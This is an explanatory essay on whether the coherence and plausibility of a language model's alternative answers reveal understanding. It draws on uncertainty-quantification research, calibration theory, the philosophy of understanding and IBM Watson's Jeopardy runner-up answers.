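# Using the coherence of a model's alternative answers as a diagnostic of understanding

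## What a model's alternative answers are and what they might show

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the user usually sees only one. The others are the model's alternative answers. Researchers can recover some of them by asking the same question many times or by having the software list the most probable replies, much as IBM's Watson showed its runner-up answers on the quiz programme *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

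Most researchers who collect alternative answers want to catch errors, since a model that answers differently each time is probably guessing. A more ambitious idea is that the alternatives are a better measure of how well the model understood the question than its confidence in its first answer. Judging this idea requires some background, starting with where the model's probabilities come from.

### From tokens to whole answers

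A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give the example of a model with a four-word vocabulary continuing "So long and thanks for". Its logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

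Once the software has picked a token, it adds the token to the text and runs the model again. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model may give "Charles" a high probability, and then, with "Charles" in place, give "Darwin" a high one. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the question, y is the answer, and T is the number of tokens in the answer. If "Charles" has probability 0.9 and "Darwin" has probability 0.95 after "Charles", the answer "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

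Top-answer confidence is the probability a model assigns to its top answer (the one it gives by taking the most probable continuation), or any other score that uses that answer alone. For systems that choose from a fixed list of labels, it is the largest probability on the list. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes one minus that probability as the simplest measure of uncertainty. In free text, longer answers tend to score lower because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1. An answer of ten tokens at 0.9 each ends up at 0.35, even though the model was fairly confident at every step. Researchers often compensate by averaging the log probabilities over the tokens, but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still warns of a length bias in scores of this kind.

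Training fits these probabilities to text. As Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, a high probability therefore means that an answer is typical, not that it is correct. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so even an absurd answer gets some probability, and "ruling out" an answer can only mean giving it a very small one.

### Three ways to draw an answer

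A separate step, decoding, uses the probabilities to select the answer that appears. The same model's answers can look consistent or scattered depending on the decoding settings.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It returns the same text each time and is the usual way to get a model's top answer, but it can miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model asked to name an American city gives "New" a probability of 0.5 and "Boston" 0.4 as the first token. After "New", it gives "York" 0.6 and "Orleans" 0.4. Greedy decoding produces "New York", which has a probability of 0.30, even though "Boston" has a probability of 0.40.

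Sampling chooses each token by chance. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. A setting called temperature changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw by dividing all the logits by a number. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words nearly equally likely. The model itself is the same at every temperature, so any measure of how much its answers vary also depends on the temperature.

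Chat systems usually also truncate the distribution before sampling, keeping only the smallest set of tokens that holds, say, 90 or 95% of the probability. Aboulalaâ explains why. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after it has to build on it. Even a five-token answer would contain one about 14% of the time. Truncation makes it less likely that a strange answer is just an unlucky draw, but it may also keep strange answers from ever appearing when the model does give them some probability.

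Beam search does not choose at random. At each step it extends every partial answer it has kept, then keeps a fixed number of the most probable results. With room for two, it would keep both "New" and "Boston" and so find Boston. At the end it returns a ranked list of distinct answers, which sampling does not. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) drew ten samples for each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. On questions with short answers, 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. The frequency of an answer gives an estimate of its probability, but repeats leave fewer samples in which to see other answers. *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (2019) notes that beam search's lists also tend to fill up with versions of one answer that differ in punctuation or a word ending. According to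 Aboulalaâ, conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. For a current chatbot, "alternative answers" will mostly mean answers from repeated sampling.

### Why the runners-up might matter

The idea that wrong answers carry information predates chatbots. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that an image classifier gives some probability to every wrong label, and that the relative sizes of these probabilities show how it generalises. For example, it may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance of it being a carrot.

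Researchers trained a large network to read handwritten digits, then trained a smaller one to reproduce the large network's whole set of probabilities, including those for wrong digits. The small network made 74 errors on the test, compared with 146 when it was trained without those probabilities and 67 for the large network. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training data, so it could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network had given to other digits. After they corrected a bias against the missing label, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

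So the probabilities of wrong labels did contain usable information about what a 3 looks like. It is less clear how much they show about understanding. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) cites later studies suggesting that such probabilities help mainly as regularisation, meaning they keep the small network from fitting its training data too closely. A digit classifier also can't give an answer of the wrong kind, because all ten of its labels are digits. And some of the probabilities are too small to detect by drawing ten samples. Hinton and colleagues mention a handwritten 2 with a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7.

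The argument is that a language model that understands a question should rule out absurd answers as well as find the right one, so its second and third choices are evidence about how it found the first. If those choices are nonsensical, the model may have reached the right answer by a method that will fail on other questions.

Testing whether coherent alternative answers show understanding requires a working definition of understanding. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that critics of language models mistakenly treat understanding as a single ability, when producing coherent language, connecting words to the world and grasping what a speaker wants are different abilities. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, avoid this dispute by defining understanding through performance. They say a system understands a subject if, across all the questions in it, its average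 score reaches a pass mark, such as 0.7 out of 1, and it almost never gives a "ridiculous" answer, one that scores 0. To have a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, a system can give one no more than about once in 2,000 questions. The subject includes natural rewordings of each question, so a system cannot pass by learning only one wording.

That definition is a good basis because it separates wrong answers from ridiculous ones. It applies only to the answers a system gives, although Leyton-Brown and Shoham remark that one could score the few most probable answers instead. A narrower sense is enough for studying alternative answers. Here, understanding means the ability to use a question's meaning to decide which answers to rule out, both for the original question and for rewordings and related questions. This is a claim about behaviour, and it leaves open whether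 the model has conscious experience.

### Three invented models and the capital of Australia

Alternative answers could be "coherent" in several very different senses. Suppose three models answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and probabilities | Canberra 0.6, Sydney 0.2, Melbourne 0.1, Perth 0.1 | Canberra 0.6, kangaroo 0.2, 1901 0.1, Pacific 0.1 | "Canberra" 0.4, "It's Canberra" 0.3, "The capital is Canberra" 0.3 |
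| Top-answer confidence | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Entropy over wordings | 1.57 bits | 1.57 bits | 1.57 bits |
| Entropy over meanings | 1.57 bits | 1.57 bits | 0 bits |

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the negative of the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm. A model that always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. Two equally probable answers give 1 bit and four give 2 bits, so 1.57 bits is fairly high for a list of four.

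Model C shows why differences in wording must be removed before answers are counted. When answers are counted by exact text, Model C is as uncertain as the other two models and less confident in its top answer, though it never names another city. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, make the same point with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", and their method groups answers by meaning before computing the entropy. Counting by meaning measures agreement, the degree to which alternative answers mean the same thing. Agreement is complete for Model C and lower, by the same amount, for Models A and B.

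Models A and B differ in how plausible their alternative answers are. An answer is plausible if it is the kind of thing the question asks for and fits what the question says, even if it is wrong. Model A's alternatives, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, are plausible because they are Australian cities. Model B's alternatives all relate to Australia (1901, for example, is the year of its federation), but none could be its capital. Top-answer confidence and entropy don't measure this difference. Both models' top answers are right, but a user who sampled from model B would get an implausible answer four times in ten.

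Model A's list does not show that it understands the question. A program that only returned well-known Australian cities, in order of how often they appear in text with the word "capital", could produce the same list without any grasp of what a capital is. One would expect plausible alternatives from a model that understands, but simpler methods can produce them too. Implausible alternatives with high probability are stronger evidence that a model does not understand, at least after one has ruled out unlucky samples and a confusing prompt.

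A model is logically consistent if its answers to related questions can all be true together. The table cannot show this because it holds answers to only one question. Sydney and Canberra cannot both be the capital, but a model that gives some probability to each is uncertain rather than inconsistent. Finding a contradiction requires asking another question. If model A names Canberra and then answers yes to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", its answers contradict each other. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a real case in which a question-answering model named Macaw answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet.

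*Consistency in Language Models* (2025) sorts such failures by the rule the model breaks, such as negation (a statement and its denial cannot both be true) or the transitive rule in the sparrow case. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) applies the test directly to probabilities, checking them against rules such as mutual exclusivity. A model that gave 0.9 to "Canberra is the capital" and 0.5 to "Sydney is the capital" would fail, since the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

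### What published measures capture

Most published measures that use alternative answers measure agreement among them. Kang and colleagues sort methods for detecting false output into those that use token probabilities, consistency (meaning agreement) across several outputs, the model's internal states, or the model's assessment of itself. Likewise, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) reserves "sampling-based" for methods that analyse variation or similarity among responses. These methods compare the responses with each other, without considering the question.

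One simple measure from this group, as Fadeeva and colleagues formulate it, is the average dissimilarity between the model's answer and all the alternatives, weighted by each alternative's probability. If two answers have similarity 1 when they mean the same and 0 when they do not, models A and B both score 0.4, and model C scores 0. A graded similarity function might separate A from B, because "Sydney" is closer to "Canberra" than "kangaroo" is, but that would be a by-product of the function. If the top answer were "kangaroo" and the others "koala" and "wombat", the same function would rate them as reassuringly close.

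Plausibility is harder to score, since someone has to judge every answer against the question. *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful* (Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) defines a plausibility score as how likely an answer appears to be correct, regardless of whether it is. For the capital of the USA, New York and Memphis are both wrong, but New York is more plausible. The researchers had the language model Llama 3.3 70B write ten wrong answers to each of 10,000 questions, rate all 100,000 for plausibility, and then compare the answers in pairs. Scores from the two procedures correlated at only 0.62 to 0.65, so even a single model's judgements of plausibility depend on how it is asked. Because the model was told to leave out the right answer, the study shows how one might grade plausibility, but not whether a model's own runners-up are plausible.

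*The Shared Word* (2026) uses human annotators to judge the plausibility of wrong answers to Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit three clues. The annotators sorted the answers by whether they fit two clues, one or none, or merely repeated a clue. Plausibility is very clearly defined here because the clues set out exactly what an answer has to satisfy. However, the experiments produced 18,866 different wrong answers, too many to annotate, so the annotators covered only some of the models. They also graded only the answers the models gave, not the alternatives the models ranked lower.

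A model's own probabilities can't reliably replace these judgements. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models do not reliably give possible events more probability than impossible ones. The models give a word more probability when it is related to its context, so they do worse when the related word describes the impossible event. Model B's "kangaroo" is an invented answer, but relatedness to the context could lead a real model to give one like it.

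### Scoring a measure: AUROC and calibration

Researchers usually judge an uncertainty measure by testing whether it predicts errors. The standard score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the measure ranks a random wrong answer as less certain than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if two wrong answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, there are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

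Calibration instead measures whether the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% each, about 70 should be correct. A confidence measure can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A model that assigns 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, because its right and wrong answers get the same score. A model that assigns 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated if it is often wrong.

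Both scores need answers that someone has marked right or wrong. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) find that most work tests its measures against correctness. They add that researchers mark correctness by different rules, such as an exact match with a reference answer or a match in meaning, and then compare the results as if the rules were the same. They also give an example of how agreement can mislead, in which samples from a very small model agreed on a wrong answer to a mathematics question, so a measure of how much the samples varied in meaning indicated low uncertainty.

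Plausibility poses a different difficulty. Models A and B are both marked right on the Canberra question, so telling them apart would not improve a measure's result on either score. A high AUROC for a measure of agreement is therefore not evidence that the runners-up were sensible, and a model with sensible runners-up may still scatter its answers widely.

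## What theory says the alternatives can reveal

If a model's probabilities are calibrated over meanings, for the whole list of answers and not only the first, then the top probability is the chance that the top answer is right, and the alternatives can't improve on that estimate. Suppose the model gives one meaning 0.6 and one other meaning 0.4 on some questions, and gives one meaning 0.6 and eight others 0.05 each on other questions. The most probable meaning is right on 60% of the questions in each group.

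Entropy treats these two cases very differently:

| Probabilities over meanings | Entropy | Chance that the top answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 60% |
| 0.6, and eight at 0.05 | 2.17 bits | 60% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 50% |

Entropy can even rank questions in the wrong order. The list of nine has more than twice the entropy of the even split, but its top answer is right more often. On a test with 1,000 questions of each kind, entropy would have an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, while the top probability would have an AUROC of 0.55.

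Entropy measures uncertainty for a different decision from the one a user makes when taking a single answer. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines uncertainty as the loss a person should expect after making the best decision their beliefs allow, so the measure depends on the loss. If the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, the measure is variance. If the task is to give a probability to every possibility and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, the measure is entropy. A user who takes one answer and loses a point if it is wrong should expect to lose 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer. The other probabilities don't affect this expected loss, and *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) uses the same reasoning to justify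 scoring a single answer.

The argument holds only if the top probability covers every wording of the same answer. In the Canberra example, Model C gave its top wording a probability of only 0.4, although all of its answers were Canberra. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings usually requires repeated sampling, so a user may need the alternatives just to measure how probable the top answer is.

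It also needs calibration, but not every failure of calibration makes the alternatives useful. If a model gives 0.9 whenever its real chance of being right is 70%, and 0.8 whenever that chance is 60%, the numbers are too high but in the right order, and a simple correction fixes them. The alternatives help to predict errors only when questions with the same top probability have different success rates and the rest of the list indicates which questions have the higher rates.

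The alternatives can still show partial knowledge. A model that splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 has narrowed the question down to two answers, and someone who checks both is sure to find the right one. With the list of nine, checking two answers finds it only 65% of the time. The two models' top answers are equally reliable, but the first model has ruled out more answers.

### Why text prediction should calibrate meanings

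How much the alternatives can reveal depends on how well calibrated real models are. Base models, which have been trained only to predict text, are usually well calibrated on the next token. It is less obvious that they should be calibrated on meanings, because nothing in their training refers to meanings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation.

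A language model can be treated as a classifier. A function sorts every possible reply into a class of replies with the same meaning, and the probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its replies. The model is calibrated if the probability of the top class matches how often that class is right.

Training minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a model gives its top meaning a probability of 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. The part of its penalty that depends on whether the top meaning is right averages −0.6 log₂ 0.7 − 0.4 log₂ 0.3, or 1.00 bits. If the model scaled down the probabilities of all replies with the top meaning until they added up to 0.6, and scaled up the rest to 0.4, this would fall to 0.97 bits. A model that is miscalibrated in this way could therefore still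 reduce its penalty.

The general version needs a little calculus. Let c be the probability of the top meaning, and let r be 1 if that meaning is right and 0 if it is wrong. An adjustment multiplies the probability of every reply with the top meaning by $e^{\varepsilon\tau(c)}$, where τ is any function of c and ε is a small number, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. With natural logarithms, the average penalty changes at the rate

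$$\left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{penalty}]\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = \mathbb{E}\big[\tau(c)\,(c - r)\big]$$

If no adjustment of this kind can lower the penalty, the right-hand side must be zero for every τ. That happens only if r averages c at every level of c, which is the definition of calibration. The converse also holds, so Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment can lower the penalty.

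The remaining two steps are partly conjecture. The first assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. The second concerns when this particular improvement is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers slightly rarer, it has to change the probabilities of its first token, when the reply could still become "Paris", "It's Paris" or a whole sentence. It can do this only if it can work out from the question how likely it is to answer Paris. The researchers prove that if the network can compute this likelihood at each point in the reply, a small addition to the network is enough to make the adjustment. They therefore expect calibration where a model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing, even if it can't tell which answer is right.

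This supports the argument against the alternatives less than it may seem to, because the theory covers only the top meaning. Suppose a model were right on 70% of questions with a 0.6/0.4 split and 50% of questions with the list of nine, and the two kinds of question were equally common. The model would be perfectly calibrated at 0.6 in the researchers' sense, but the rest of the list would still be informative. Ruling this out requires calibration of the whole distribution, which Nakkiran and colleagues regard as too strong to hold in general because it involves too many adjustments for a model to learn from examples. So the alternatives may help to predict errors even in a base model that fits their theory perfectly.

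### How the predictions fared

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. This prediction doesn't cover models trained further with reinforcement learning or similar methods, which reward good answers instead of minimising the same penalty. It also doesn't cover chain-of-thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The theory requires that a model can predict its own answers, and on a hard mathematics problem it usually can't until it has done the working.

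Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on open models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of two mathematics sets and two factual sets. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching was not enough. They asked for answers in a few words, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a chain of thought. In total, they tested more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer format.

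Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Calibration also differed little between one-word and full-sentence answers, as one would expect if it depends on predicting the meaning of an answer and not its phrasing.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident, that is, too many of the 50 samples shared one meaning. Post-trained models differ from base models in many ways, so the most useful comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model. The second had also been trained to imitate example answers, which keeps the original kind of penalty. The third was the second version trained further with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.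 Only the third was badly miscalibrated. This fits the theory closely, but it is a single family of models, and the theory did not require the third version to be miscalibrated.

Chain-of-thought made models miscalibrated on both mathematics sets. Base models became underconfident. On school mathematics problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but made up well under 100% of the samples. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on competition problems. The same base models were calibrated on the same questions when they had to answer immediately, so the mathematics itself did not cause the miscalibration.

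The researchers also tested the self-prediction condition directly. For each of five sizes of the base model Qwen2.5, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's distribution of final answers straight from the question. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on came close and poorly calibrated where it didn't. There were only 15 data points, all from one model family and one set of school problems. The add-on predicted poorly in the five cases that used chain-of-thought and in the one where the smallest model answered in sentences. The result supports the theory, but much of it repeats the contrast between reasoning first and answering at once.

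A typical chatbot has had reinforcement learning and may reason before it answers, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the share of its answers with the most common meaning matches the chance that this meaning is right. This removes the main premise of the argument against the alternatives, so they could help, but it doesn't show that they do. Nakkiran and colleagues also expect even base models to be poorly calibrated on TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, because its questions are not a typical sample of training text.

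### Missing knowledge and several right answers

The discussion so far has assumed that a question has one right answer. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compares two medical questions. When the question is which hormone someone with type 1 diabetes lacks, the only right answer is insulin, so a model that spreads its answers over several hormones is missing knowledge. But someone with type 2 diabetes might take metformin, a sulfonylurea or one of several other drugs, so a model that spreads its answers over these drugs may not be missing any knowledge.

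The researchers separate the two with an identity from information theory. Let p* be the distribution of correct answers and p the model's distribution. Then

$$-\sum_k p^*_k \log p_k = H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. H(p*) is the entropy of the correct answers, which no amount of knowledge can reduce. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p matches p* and grows as they differ more, so it measures the knowledge the model lacks. When there is only one correct answer, H(p*) is zero and the divergence is −log of the probability the model gave to that answer.

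In that special case, entropy works because a model with high entropy has given no answer a high probability, including the right one. Low entropy offers a weaker guarantee. The model may have put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, and Tomov and colleagues can prove only that this is rare for a model that does well on average. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) focuses its criticism on this weakness. It argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other and so cannot detect a stable wrong answer.

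When a question has several correct answers, a model can have high entropy without missing any knowledge, or low entropy while missing some. For example, Tomov and colleagues ask for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. They estimate p* from how often Wikipedia supports each answer, which gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model with exactly those probabilities has an entropy of 0.91 bits and is missing no knowledge. A model that gives Canberra 0.67 and Sydney 0.33 as the capital of Australia has the same entropy but is missing 0.58 bits of knowledge.

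No formula that uses only a model's answer probabilities can tell whether the model is missing knowledge. Whatever probabilities the model gives to K answers, the correct distribution might be identical, in which case nothing is missing. Or the only correct answer might be the one the model rated lowest. That answer has a probability of at most 1/K, so the missing knowledge would be at least log K. This limit applies to the top probability as well as to entropy, and in the paper's experiments the usual measures did little better than chance on questions with several right answers.

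One can object to their standard. A model that only ever names Elsa is never wrong, but the formula counts it as missing a great deal because it gives Anna almost no probability. That makes sense if the aim is to reproduce how often each answer appears in text, but less sense if the aim is to answer correctly.

The names of the two sources are also confusing. Researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for missing knowledge and "aleatoric uncertainty" for the spread that would remain with full knowledge. Bickford Smith and colleagues complain that the field uses these two words for many different quantities, and the papers here also use them differently. Aichberger and colleagues call the entropy of a single model's answers aleatoric, while Tomov and colleagues use that word only for the spread among correct answers and treat the model's entropy as an attempt to measure epistemic uncertainty.

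Ambiguous questions produce a similar mixture. "Who won the championship in 2024?" has a different answer for each sport. One way to detect ambiguity is to write out the possible readings, have the model answer each, and see how much the answers differ. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, point out that the model's ignorance can distort this test. A model that can answer only one reading may give the same guess for all of them, which hides the ambiguity, while one that is sensitive to phrasing may answer two versions of the same reading differently, which makes a clear question look ambiguous. They suggest counting the distinct readings instead of comparing answers, which detected ambiguous questions slightly better (an AUROC of 0.63 against 0.61). *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding information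 about ambiguity to an uncertainty score improved the prediction of errors for every model and dataset it tested.

The impossibility proof covers formulas that use only the probabilities. The answers themselves give a reader more information. Elsa and Anna can both be princesses in *Frozen*, but Canberra and Sydney can't both be the capital of Australia. A reader must understand the question to see this, but needn't know the answer. This is one reason to look at what the alternatives are as well as how much they vary.

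### Understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions

Philosophers have a separate reason to care about alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts knowledge, which can come in isolated pieces, with understanding, which usually involves seeing how things are connected. For example, a person can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing about rain. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argues that people who understand something primarily grasp causal relationships in the world, or more broadly modal ones (what is possible and what depends on what), rather than a proposition.

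On this view, someone who understands a thing can say what would happen if it were different. The philosopher James Woodward built an influential account of explanation around such what-if questions in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Grimm's 2017 work, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, represents what a person grasps as a map of variables joined by arrows. Someone who understands the map can anticipate how changing one variable would change the others. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an engine they have never seen. Alison Hills calls a similar ability cognitive control. A person might accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy. On Hills's account, they understand why it is right only if they can also use that connection, for example to draw new conclusions.

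On these accounts, a single correct answer is weak evidence of understanding, since anyone can repeat an answer they have heard. The accounts also cast doubt on confidence as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by the psychologist Frank Keil on people who believe they understand how a helicopter takes off and turn out to be badly wrong. Confidence and understanding might be more closely related in a language model than in a person, but we shouldn't assume that.

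A model's alternatives come closer to what these philosophers have in mind, because they show which possibilities the model has left open, but they still don't answer what-if questions. If a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.2 as the capital of Australia, that shows the model is unsure, but not under what circumstances Sydney would be the right answer. To find that out, we have to change the question and see whether the list changes as it should. If the question becomes which Australian city has the most people, Sydney should move to the top. If it becomes the capital of New Zealand, the Australian cities should all drop to almost zero. A program that only returns well-known Australian cities would fail both tests.

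Some philosophers don't accept that understanding is a special ability. Emily Sullivan argues that ordinary knowledge already requires such abilities. To know that a traffic light is red, for example, a person must be someone who would have noticed if it had been green. Kareem Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial". If they are right, what-if questions test how solid a model's knowledge is, rather than something beyond knowledge. The disagreement matters little for choosing a test, since both sides would want to see how the model's answers change with the facts.

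### Block's machine

A harder problem is whether any pattern of answers can show understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for up to an hour. Its programmers have somehow listed every sensible conversation of that length. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it repeats the search using the whole conversation so far. Everything it types is sensible, but Block concludes that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence belongs to the people who wrote the list.

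Because the machine picks at random, it has alternative answers, all of them sensible. It would also handle what-if questions, because its list includes conversations that contain them. It would pass Leyton-Brown and Shoham's performance-based test of understanding, and a researcher who sampled it a thousand times would find nothing wrong. Block uses the machine to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced. If he is right, coherent alternatives cannot by themselves prove that a model uses the meaning of a question, however many a researcher collects.

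Block's argument is about what is logically possible, so his machine did not have to be practical. Real models have limited memory, which affects what one can infer about them. If a question has ten words and each word has 20 possible choices, there are about 10 trillion possible questions, or more than 100 for every parameter in a model with 70 billion parameters. A model that gave sensible answers to a random selection of these questions could not be looking each one up. It would have to be using some method that works across many questions, although its answers alone would not show what that method was or whether it amounted to understanding.

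The inference is much weaker for a single question. A model could easily have memorized a list of Australian cities, because the capital of Australia is a common enough subject for its training text to include such a list. Sensible alternatives are stronger evidence of understanding when the question is new, and stronger still when they change correctly each time the question changes.

Block's example shows that a machine can behave well without understanding. It gives no reason to think that a machine that understands could regularly behave as if it didn't, so bad alternatives still count against a model, whatever is going on inside it. A high probability for "kangaroo" as a capital city is one such case, with the same allowance as before for unlucky samples and confusing prompts.

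## What ranked lists of candidates have shown

Watson is one of the few systems that have shown their runner-up answers to the public. When it beat the *Jeopardy!* champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter in February 2011, the broadcast displayed its three highest-scoring answers to each clue and its confidence in each. Lieberman (2011), in *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2*, liked the display because it revealed what else the program had considered, some of which was very strange.

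### Watson's runners-up

The New Atlantis (2011), a magazine about technology and society, described a clue in the category "Name the Decade" that mentioned the sentencing of the Nazi war criminal Klaus Barbie and the first use of DNA to convict someone. The right response was the 1980s, but none of Watson's top three answers was a decade. The magazine also reported that, on another clue, Watson listed "Steve Wynn" and "Stephen A. Wynn" as separate answers, although they are the same person.

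*IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight* (Lux, 2011) quotes a member of a computing mailing list who remembered another case. The clue gave a year in the 1600s and asked who held the Lucasian chair, a mathematics professorship at Cambridge. Watson chose Newton, with Stephen Hawking second. Hawking did hold the chair, though three centuries later, so he is the right kind of answer but conflicts with the year in the clue. This is only one viewer's memory of a broadcast, but it bears directly on the idea that runners-up reveal understanding, because the top answer was right and only the runner-up was absurd.

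Many of the other odd lists had the right answer in second place:

| What the clue asked for | Watson's top answer | Watson's second answer |
|---|---|---|
| The killer of three *Harry Potter* characters | Harry Potter, 37% | Voldemort, 20% (right) |
| Where the Schengen Agreement removed controls | passport, 33% | Border, 14% (right) |
| Entering a private place to listen in secretly | eavesdropper, 79% | eavesdropping, 49% (right) |
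| A US city with airports named for a war hero and a battle | Toronto | Chicago (right) |

The first three examples come from The New Atlantis. CIO Insight's *IBM's Watson Wins Jeopardy Match, Despite U.S. Geography Stumble* reported that Chicago was Watson's second choice on the last clue, in the category "U.S. Cities". In each of these near misses, Watson ranked the right answer close behind a wrong one that a person would have rejected at once.

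The New Atlantis argued that these errors showed matching without understanding. Watson did well when a clue contained keywords that led to the answer, much as they would in a search engine. When the keywords didn't help, it often named the wrong type of thing, which a program that processed language well would not do. The magazine suggested that any moderately educated person could immediately tell which answers on Watson's list made no sense and which might be right. It thought a contestant who could see the list would be unbeatable. In MIT CSAIL's *The Brains Behind Watson*, Boris Katz, an MIT researcher on question answering, drew a similar conclusion from the Toronto error, although he admired how well Watson weighed thousands of candidates against each other.

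These examples can't show how often Watson's runners-up were absurd, because the critics picked the memorable ones. Lux also wondered whether the display was at fault, which might have been added late for entertainment.

### Where Watson's candidates came from

Watson's defenders also replied that the program collected candidates by searching text and judged them afterwards, so an absurd runner-up might reflect how it searched and be weak evidence of how well it had analysed the clue.

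IBM's technical papers support much of this. *Finding needles in the haystack*, by Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, describes how Watson turned each clue into search queries and retrieved up to 55 documents and about 20 short passages. Its candidate answers were the documents' titles and phrases in the passages that had their own Wikipedia articles. The main extraction methods ignored the type of answer the clue required. On 3,344 unseen clues, the candidates included the right answer 87% of the time, and Watson ranked it first 71% of the time. For about one clue in six, Watson listed the right answer but ranked another candidate first.

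IBM had first tried the opposite order, deciding what type of answer a clue wanted and then looking only for answers of that type. In *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing*, Welty, Murdock and colleagues explain why this failed. In 20,000 clues they found about 5,000 words for the type of answer, including "scarefest" for a horror film and "conveyance" for a hot-air balloon. IBM's list of just over 100 types covered fewer than half the clues. Even for those types, the software identified the type in the clue only about 70% of the time and found matching names in the text about 70% of the time. Both steps had to work, so it could succeed on at most 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of those clues.

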